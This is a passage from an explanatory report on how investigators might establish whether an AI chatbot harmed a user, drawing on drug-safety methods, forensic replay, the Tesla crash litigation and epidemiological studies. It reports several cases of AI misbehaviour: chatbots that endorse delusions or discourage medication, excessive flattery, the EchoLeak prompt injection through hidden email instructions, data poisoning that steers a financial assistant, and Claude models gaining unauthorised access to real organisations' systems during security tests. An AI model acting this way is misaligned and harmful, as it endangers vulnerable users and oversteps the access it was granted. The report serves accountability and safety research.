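In other published cases, patients were treated at the same time as they stopped or reduced their chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and agreed limits on his chatbot use. He improved over about three months, and his stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections. The chatbot probably harmed him mainly by keeping him off his medication.

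The London patient whom Shah and Morrin describe had a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he was also taking an antipsychotic, sleeping properly and staying off drugs. He later refused the antipsychotic and kept improving, so the medication probably doesn't explain his whole recovery, but abstinence from psychedelics still could.

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared within three weeks on medication. She had a depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder. An underlying illness could account for both episodes, though the chatbot may have helped trigger the first.

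None of these cases isolates the effect of stopping, because hospital care changes a patient's sleep, drug use, medication and company all at once. Even a test that isolated it would be hard to interpret. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes its rechallenge as supportive rather than confirmatory, because about a quarter of the drug was still in the patient's body after the two-week break. Beliefs don't clear at a predictable rate as drugs do, so a delusion that a chatbot started might last long after the man stopped using it. A chatbot with a memory feature might also resume the old conversation when he returned.

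Hospital records offer more cases but less detail. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. The search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

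### How far assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists grade 63 published cases. When assessors had only the definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", pairs of them reached kappas of 0.21 to 0.40. With the questionnaire, the range rose to 0.69 to 0.86. Most of the remaining disagreement was about other possible causes, which the invented man's family and the developer also dispute.

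The Liverpool tool, a descendant of the questionnaire, later produced worse results. Its developers reported a kappa of 0.43 on published cases (*Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*). Mouton, Mehta and colleagues had four experienced assessors grade 48 South African hospital cases (*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, 2017). Kappa was 0.27 with the Liverpool tool and 0.61 with the WHO-UMC categories, so the more explicit method produced less agreement. Whichever method they used, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", so each side in a lawsuit could look for an expert whose leaning favours its case.

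Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that even assessors who agree might all be wrong, since no independent test shows which reactions a drug caused.

### Looking for a pattern across reports

A single report is usually too weak to act on, so regulators also look for drugs with an unusually high share of one kind of report. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The table uses invented numbers to show how it would apply to an AI incident database.

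| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | a = 30 | b = 270 | 300 |
| All other AI systems | c = 100 | d = 3,900 | 4,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Delusions make up 10 per cent of reports about the chatbot and 2.5 per cent of reports about the others, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. Analysts often flag a pair when its PRR is at least 2, it has at least three reports, and its chi-square statistic, which tests whether the gap could be due to chance, is at least 4 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). Here the chi-square is about 51.

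This would justify a study, but it would not show that the chatbot causes delusions or even that its users have them more often, because the formula counts only reports, not users. If the chatbot had attracted half as many complaints about other harms, its PRR would rise to 7.3 with no additional reports of delusions. If a privacy scandal added 700 complaints, the PRR would fall to 1.2 and the warning would disappear. Anyone who can generate complaints can therefore raise or lower the ratio.

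The patients in one drug's reports may also differ from those in other drugs' reports. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found disproportionately many reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The number was no longer disproportionate once the analysts left out people who also took antidepressants. Heavy chatbot users may likewise include many people who were already unwell, and controlled studies would have to test this.

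### Reports that follow the news

In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national centre received about six reports of side effects a month before any press coverage, and 79 a month during four months of television coverage in 2018. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether people felt worse or were reporting symptoms they already had.

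Semaglutide is an example of how publicity can produce a statistical signal. European regulators began reviewing its psychiatric safety in July 2023. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) found that panic attacks rose from 6.7 to 42 per 10,000 American semaglutide reports between 2018–2022 and 2023–2024. Over the whole period, the odds that a report concerned a panic attack were five times as high for semaglutide as for dulaglutide, a similar drug. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for treatment reduced the odds ratio to 2.8. Among reports from before July 2023, the adjusted ratio was 1.4, which was compatible with no difference. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss versions of these drugs.

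AI incident databases are more exposed to this problem because they take most of their cases from the news. A wave of articles about chatbots and psychosis would raise the PRR even if no more people became ill.

### What AI incident databases could adopt

The databases could start using the WHO-UMC categories now. Two assessors could grade each case independently, and the databases could publish both grades. Most entries would probably be "unassessable", which would at least stop readers from treating them as findings. Editors could also add fields for the dates when the person started, stopped and resumed using the system, the date of first symptoms, and other possible causes. They could calculate proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) if they label harms consistently and mark the dates of major news coverage.

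Better forms would not supply the missing evidence. Drug regulators can often go back to the doctor who reported a case, and manufacturers have a legal duty to report. An editor working from a newspaper article usually has no clinician to ask, no record of what happened after the person stopped using the AI system, and no way to check the hours of use or the model version. In the invented man's case, the hospital has his medical notes and the developer has the usage log.

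## Reconstructing the event from records and replays

An investigator with both the hospital's notes and the developer's log could work out the order of events over the invented man's ten weeks, including whether the long sessions came before or after the bad nights and what he had typed just before the chatbot agreed with him in week nine. The order of events rules out some causes, but it doesn't show what would otherwise have happened, so she would then rerun the chatbot with something changed. Both steps require records, and many of them disappear within days or weeks.

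### Collecting evidence before it disappears

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the processors running the model is the shortest-lived, since the system may overwrite it between one request and the next. The context window is next. It contains all the text the model received for a given reply: the user's message, the earlier conversation, the developer's hidden instructions and anything other software added, such as search results. Unless someone logged it, it is usually gone once the model has replied. Logs last as long as somebody keeps them, and a chatbot's saved memories change as people use it. The model's weights and training data are the most stable.

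Investigators should first collect the evidence within their reach that is likely to disappear soonest. The stable evidence often explains the most, but the developer usually holds it, which is a problem for an injured person.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. If the developer in the invented case deleted logs after 30 days, the log of the week-nine reply would be gone about three weeks after the man went into hospital, probably before his sister had thought of calling a lawyer.

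She should therefore export the conversation, keep his phone, and ask the developer in writing to preserve its copy. She can also have someone compute a hash of the exported file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Similarly, in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer put a wrecked car on hold until they know what happened, because the insurer will probably write it off.

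Different records would help with different parts of the man's story:

| Record | What it could establish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Whether he or the chatbot first suggested that the neighbours were signalling | Both |
| Model version and settings | Whether the version from week six wrote the week-nine reply | Developer |
| System instructions | Whether the developer had told the model to be agreeable, or how to respond to signs of illness | Developer |
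| Tool calls (the model's requests to other software) and saved memories | Whether a web search or an old note brought the neighbours back into the conversation | Mostly the developer |
| Phone and sleep data | Whether he slept less before or after his use increased | The man |
| Timestamps | The order of all these events | Both |

### Turning records into hypotheses

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how the developer built the AI system and are the same for every user. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act.

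One bad reply can involve all of these. The invented chatbot might have endorsed the delusion because training had rewarded agreement, because a saved memory described the man as unusually observant, and because the model didn't treat his message as a sign of illness. The developer's training records would help test the first explanation, and the saved memories would test the second. For the third, an investigator might read the model's reasoning trace, the text in which some models work through a problem before replying, but a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

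Even complete access may not make the cause obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company knew everything it had changed but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the flattery.

Investigators can usually establish much less from public information. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. They learned from public advisories that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions. But they could not determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, two failures that Microsoft would need to repair differently.

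### How much depends on access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier has full access, including to the weights and training data. It traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model, and reports this with high confidence.

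The firm can see only its own logs, instructions, document store and tool calls. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its transaction checks ran as configured, which makes two explanations less likely but doesn't identify the right one. A regulator that has only inputs and outputs can show that the assistant systematically behaves harmfully, but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in the material it was working with. The supplier has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

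Nobody has yet evaluated this scheme on a collection of real investigations. It grades confidence by access and ignores motive. The supplier has the best methods but may also have the most to lose. If it had reported finding no poisoned examples, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked. Even an honest supplier could miss them, because methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to its training data are approximate.

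The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems require those systems to record events automatically. This would give people with partial access more records to examine, though not ordinarily in a chatbot case.

In the invented example, the man's sister has the transcript and can test the version on sale today. The developer's logs would show which version he used, its instructions and its saved memories, and the training data might explain why that version agreed so readily. All of this evidence is about why the chatbot replied as it did. To find out how the reply affected him, an investigator also needs his messages, his medical notes and accounts from people who saw him that week.

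### Rerunning the conversation

In a replay, the investigator loads the recorded conversation up to the message about the neighbours, with the instructions and saved memories from that night, and has the model reply. She does this many times because chatbots normally generate their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different replies. Then she changes one thing, such as the model version, and repeats the process.

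Suppose she runs the invented man's conversation 200 times on the version he used in week nine and 200 times on a version the developer released after he went into hospital. Two psychiatrists, who don't know which version produced each reply, mark the replies that endorse the delusion.

| Version | Harmful replies | Rate | 95 per cent uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week nine | 14 of 200 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
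| Later | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

If the two versions were equally prone to such replies, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 experiments. The versions therefore almost certainly differ, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The older version's rate is an estimated seven times the newer version's, with a range of 1.6 to 30 times. Reruns are easy to do, and 2,000 of each version would narrow that range to roughly 4 to 11 times if the rates stayed the same.

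The result is good evidence that the week-nine version was more likely than the later one to endorse this delusion at this point in the conversation. It also shows that the developer could build a version that rarely did so. The investigator would still have to rerun the version from before the week-six update to establish whether that update made the chatbot worse.

The developer could argue that the man was unlucky, because the version he used gave an acceptable reply 93 per cent of the time. His lawyer could answer that he sent many such messages. If he sent 30, and each had an independent 7 per cent chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply was 89 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the later version. The replies would not be independent, though, because one that endorses a delusion stays in the conversation and may make the next more likely to do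 the same.

The 400 reruns cannot show how the man would have responded to a different reply in week nine. He might have dropped the idea, argued, or asked again until the chatbot agreed. His next message would have depended on the reply, so once a rerun departs from the recorded conversation, the record no longer shows what he would have said. The investigator could have another model play his part, but she would be testing that model's imitation of a man with delusions. She cannot put him back into week nine with the same sleep, the same cannabis use and no memory of what followed. Replay can therefore support a claim about the reply, but it cannot settle whether the reply contributed to his illness.

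### When the original system has gone

A faithful rerun also needs the original model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a developer may update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and stored information that produced it. Without this link, an outside investigator usually has to assume she is testing the right system. In the invented case, a developer that tested only its current version would find 2 harmful replies in 200 and could truthfully report that its chatbot hardly ever endorses delusions.

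Memory features cause a similar problem. A new account has none of the notes that the chatbot saved about the man over nine weeks, and his own account may have different notes by now. If the developer kept the old notes, an investigator should rerun the conversation with and without them, because a large difference in the results would suggest that the memory feature contributed to what the chatbot said.

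Under strict conditions, a rerun can reproduce the original exactly. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, did this with fixed model weights, a fixed random seed and one request at a time, since processing several requests together changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Commercial chatbots rarely meet these conditions, so most investigators will have to compare rates. Exact replay can also help authenticate a transcript, because a model that reproduces a long disputed reply word for word almost certainly wrote it.

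### Edited logs and identical transcripts

Authentication matters because either side could edit the record. The man's family could delete replies that urged him to see a doctor, and the developer could delete the ones that encouraged him. Du and Chen's system, AUDITA, is meant for factories where AI agents and robots give one another orders. Each agent signs its messages cryptographically, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. AUDITA stores these messages in a record that people can add to but cannot change undetected, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can all verify it.

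After an accident, AUDITA first discards commands whose intended effects never reached the physical world. It then looks for the smallest set of commands that would have to be different for the accident not to happen, sometimes while holding other facts fixed. Each agent behind those commands gets a degree of responsibility:

Responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of commands changed + number of other facts held fixed)

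A single but-for cause scores 1. If two robots receive separate orders and either order would have injured the worker, both orders would have to change to prevent the injury, so each scores ½. AUDITA can therefore assign responsibility in overdetermined cases, where the but-for test fails. It treats a missing command, such as a stop order that a supervisor never sent, the same way. Finally, it reruns the event without the suspected cause to confirm that the harm disappears, and checks separately whether each agent broke a rule that applied to it.

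Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated factory accidents whose patterns come from 42 public records of real robot accidents. They score each method by the total gap between the responsibility it assigns and the correct answer, so zero is perfect. Across five patterns with 300 accidents each, AUDITA's average error was 0. The best language-model judge, which read the log and named a culprit, averaged 0.303. In another 300 cases where nobody was to blame, AUDITA assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

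Two of the five patterns have identical transcripts, which show two commands that could each have caused the accident. In one pattern both commands took effect, while in the other a lockout stopped the second from reaching the machinery. The correct answer is shared responsibility in the first pattern and sole responsibility in the second, but anyone who reads only the transcript must give the same answer for both and will get one wrong. AUDITA tells them apart by checking what physically happened. The invented man's transcript has the same limitation, since the week-nine reply looks the same whether he read it ten times or had already fallen asleep.

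Forged entries did not change AUDITA's verdicts, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. When entries were deleted, AUDITA reported a wider range of possible responsibility and flagged whose messages were missing. Signatures can't stop an insider with a valid key from acting in bad faith. In all 600 trials of such attacks, the insider made a rule-abiding agent a genuine cause of the accident, though AUDITA never found that agent culpable.

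AUDITA's perfect score on CulpaBench mainly shows that it applies its definition of responsibility correctly, because the separate software that worked out the correct answers used the same definition. In a less artificial test, on language-model agents solving school maths problems, AUDITA's error was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language-model judge. But on 184 existing logs that could not be rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA found the responsible agent 41 per cent of the time, no better than the language models' 41 to 51 per cent. When Du and Chen changed the rules but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in about 70 per cent of incidents. AUDITA also covers only harms that occur at a definite moment, which excludes harms such as a delusion that builds up over weeks.

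### The missing Tesla data

In a road crash, the car records much of what physically happened. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He looked down for a phone he had dropped, drove through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, McGee's car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of its camera and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion.

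Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for this data in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start.

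The recovery could easily have failed. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a Tesla technician worked on the car's components in 2019 at a police investigator's request, and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. Tesla later proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker working for the claimants objected, because starting the computer can launch software updates that overwrite data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key files within minutes.

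Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) presents all this as a deliberate cover-up. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy. The judge, Beth Bloom, found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had withheld or tried to destroy data on purpose. She ordered it to pay what the claimants had spent on obtaining and analysing the data. Negligence affected the claimants much as concealment would have, and they got the evidence only because the police had kept the computers for five years. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract such data from a crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls.

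Once they had the video, the two sides disagreed about what it showed. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said this proved McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the claimants' lawyer said it proved the car had failed to warn him. The jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla, which has appealed.

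Car data can also clear the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Simulating a crash

Driving researchers test claims like those about McGee's car by simulating the crash. They reconstruct each vehicle's path and speed, replace one driver or system with another, and run the same few seconds again to see whether the vehicles still collide. A simplified version needs only the formula for stopping distance:

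Distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before braking and a is how quickly the brakes slow the car. Insurance Journal (2026) puts McGee's speed at about 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second. The table assumes that he kept to that speed until he braked and then slowed by 8 metres per second each second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Alternative | Distance available | Distance needed | Result |
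|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes by itself at 170 feet | 52 m | 48 m | Stops just in time |
| The car warns at 170 feet and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds later | 52 m | 90 m | Hits at about 55 mph |
| The car warns at 350 feet and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds later | 107 m | 90 m | Stops in time |

The claimants said that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from at least 350 feet (107 metres) away. An earlier warning would then have prevented the crash, but only if McGee had reacted quickly. If he had needed 2.5 seconds because he was reaching for his phone, the car would have needed 117 metres to stop and would have hit the parked vehicle at about 29 mph. The physics is reliable, but the result depends on a guess about the driver's reaction, and each side can choose a guess that suits it.

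In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that it had run its own tests of the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and that none could have avoided this collision. It added that emergency braking at the time was designed for obstacles in the car's own lane, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. If the tests were sound, they are good evidence against a claim that Tesla's braking was worse than its competitors'. But the claimants also argued that Tesla should not have allowed Autopilot to operate on that road. Assessing that claim requires a comparison with a Model S that did not allow Autopilot there, and track tests cannot establish whether McGee would have reached for his phone while steering for himself.

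### A developer investigating itself

Tesla's opponents found a second copy of the evidence in police storage, but an AI developer's internal logs seldom have one. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own transcripts. The organisations could have examined their own servers, but only the transcripts would show what instructions the models had received and what they did before each intrusion.

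In September, Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. On this account, the misconfiguration and the models' conduct were both but-for causes. The misconfiguration was in another company's test environment, so Anthropic could easily have blamed it alone. Its criticism of its own models is therefore more credible.

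Anthropic's count of incidents is harder to trust. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, and they missed a fourth case. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. A wider search is less likely to leave out transcripts that contain incidents, but it doesn't show how often the search misses incidents in the transcripts it covers. Anthropic could measure this by adding transcripts of known incidents and counting how many the search finds.

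Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. METR can therefore check material that Anthropic did not select for its own report, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was in a stronger position when it reported a separate incident involving Claude in August. That incident came from the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the institute did not rely on Anthropic to discover it.

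## Comparing people who used the system with people who did not

No replay can show whether chatbots that endorse delusions can make people ill at all, which is a question of general causation. Epidemiologists answer it by comparing the rate of illness among people with an exposure to the rate among similar people without it, and the hard part is finding a similar group.

### How many cases would occur anyway

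In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, and roughly 25 in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode. If ChatGPT had no effect on either, the expected numbers among its users would still be:

800 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year

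800 million × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 first psychotic episodes a year

That is about 200 suicides and 550 first episodes every day, mostly among people who had used the chatbot within the past week. Altman's count is more than a year old, and a larger one would raise both totals in proportion. If users are younger than the general population, more first episodes will coincide with chatbot use, because the onset of psychosis peaks between the ages of 18 and 21. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a finding that 22 per cent of Americans in that age group use generative AI for mental health advice.

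A hundred lawsuits therefore can't establish an effect, because coincidence alone would produce far more cases than that. But those coincidental cases could also hide a real effect. Suppose that heavy use raises the risk of a first episode by half, but only in the heaviest 1 per cent of users. Those 8 million people would have 3,000 first episodes a year instead of 2,000. The extra 1,000 would raise the total among all users from 200,000 to 201,000, a change too small to notice. If a chatbot prevented 1,000 suicides a year, that benefit would be just as hard to detect.

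OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people. Windows Central described these people as actively turning to the chatbot for mental health help, which OpenAI had not measured. Without the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether the chatbot made these problems more or less common.

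The rates may also include many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 400 users in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 4 in every 10,000 of the others would flag about 720 people, or 0.07 per cent of users. More than half of those flags would be false alarms.

### How heavy users differ from other people

Distressed and lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who use companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. They might have seen less of their friends because of the chatbot, or turned to it because they had few friends.

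The early stages of an illness can also increase use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a crisis. Julia Sheffield, an investigator in Bergson and colleagues' Tennessee study of hospital records, says that people who are becoming psychotic are vulnerable to chatbots because "they are hungry for answers". Their search for answers could also explain their heavy use.

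Heavy users are also a small and unusual group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a few users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. These people may differ from everyone else in their work, sleep and drug use, and in many ways that nobody has measured.

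Such differences could account for all of the apparent effect in the invented man's case. Of 10,000 men like him who used the chatbot heavily, 30 went into hospital, compared with 15 of 10,000 who used no chatbot. Suppose 2,000 of the heavy users were already relapsing when they started, but only 1,000 of the non-users were. If 1.5 per cent of the relapsing men in both groups went into hospital, and nobody else did, the totals would be 30 and 15, giving a risk ratio of 2 even though the chatbot had no effect.

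### Randomised trials

A randomised trial removes all of these differences except those left by chance. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the lonely, the sleepless and the newly ill end up in each group in roughly equal numbers. Random assignment also balances differences that nobody has thought to measure.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at MIT. Four of the paper's co-authors were OpenAI employees. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 4. People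 assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, by 0.03.

The trial's most worrying finding was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much time to spend, so the randomisation doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for someone whose marriage broke down in the second week and who then began talking to ChatGPT for longer.

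Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4, so the assignment affected how much time they spent. Comparing people in each group who spent six minutes a day would match typical voice users with unusually keen text users, and randomisation doesn't make those people alike. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say the season or holidays could explain the drop.

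*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 2,028 adults in Britain. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant was randomly assigned one version and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warm versions made no difference to emotional health, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average effect at this level of use must have been very small.

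People assigned to emotional conversations finished with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, although that comparison wasn't randomised. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. Warm versions of the chatbot increased attachment. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

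Testing a claim about sycophancy requires a trial that changes only sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, but they spent just as much time with other people. The effect is small, but the neutral chatbot is a suitable baseline for a claim about design.

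*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

Participants in all these trials used the systems far less than the invented man, who spent four hours a day on his. In the MIT trial, the average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The trials were also much too small to detect an effect on psychosis. Researchers would need about 94,000 people in each group for a year, or 1.2 million for four weeks, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the ordinary rate of first episodes.

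An ethics committee would not let researchers give people with a history of psychosis a flattering chatbot for four hours a night, but it might let them give half of a clinic's patients a more cautious model or help with using chatbots less. Relapse is common among such patients, so the trial could be fairly small. If 20 per cent would normally relapse within a year and the change reduced this to 14 per cent, about 610 patients in each group would be enough.

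### Cohort studies that imitate a trial

When researchers can't run a trial, they can describe the one they would have run and look for people in existing records who fit it. For the invented man's question, they could take men with an earlier psychotic episode and no current symptoms, and compare those who started using a chatbot heavily in a given month with those who started another absorbing night-time habit, such as online gaming. They would match the groups on sleep, cannabis use and number of earlier episodes, then count admissions from the day each man started.

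Starting the count on that day includes people who became ill soon after starting and then stopped. Researchers who compare established users with non-users miss these people, which is a common mistake. Leaving out men who already have symptoms and disregarding admissions in the first few weeks reduces the distortion from early illness. But matching deals only with recorded differences, so a man who has told nobody about his suspicions would still look healthy at the start.

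Hospital records don't usually contain reliable information about chatbot use, and the two largest record studies only count cases. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The records contained over ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

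The Danish cases are 0.07 per cent of patients, about five times the 0.013 per cent in Tennessee. The two rates are hard to compare because the Danish team also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, while the Tennessee team counted only psychosis. Neither team established how many patients used chatbots without coming to harm, so neither can calculate a risk ratio.

Trends in these records are also hard to interpret. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, attributes part of the increase in cases to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 24 of the 28 Tennessee cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 57 per cent of the study period fell after that release, so 16 cases would be expected in that period if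 they were spread evenly. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o causing harm, but also with growing use of chatbots and doctors starting to ask about them.

Studies of social media can include a comparison group. According to a summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found that several kinds of distressed language increased among users of AI companions. This is better evidence than a count of cases, but social media posts contain little about sleep, drug use or medical history. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such loss of contact in their three-week trial, which may have been too short for it to develop.

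### Comparing a person with himself

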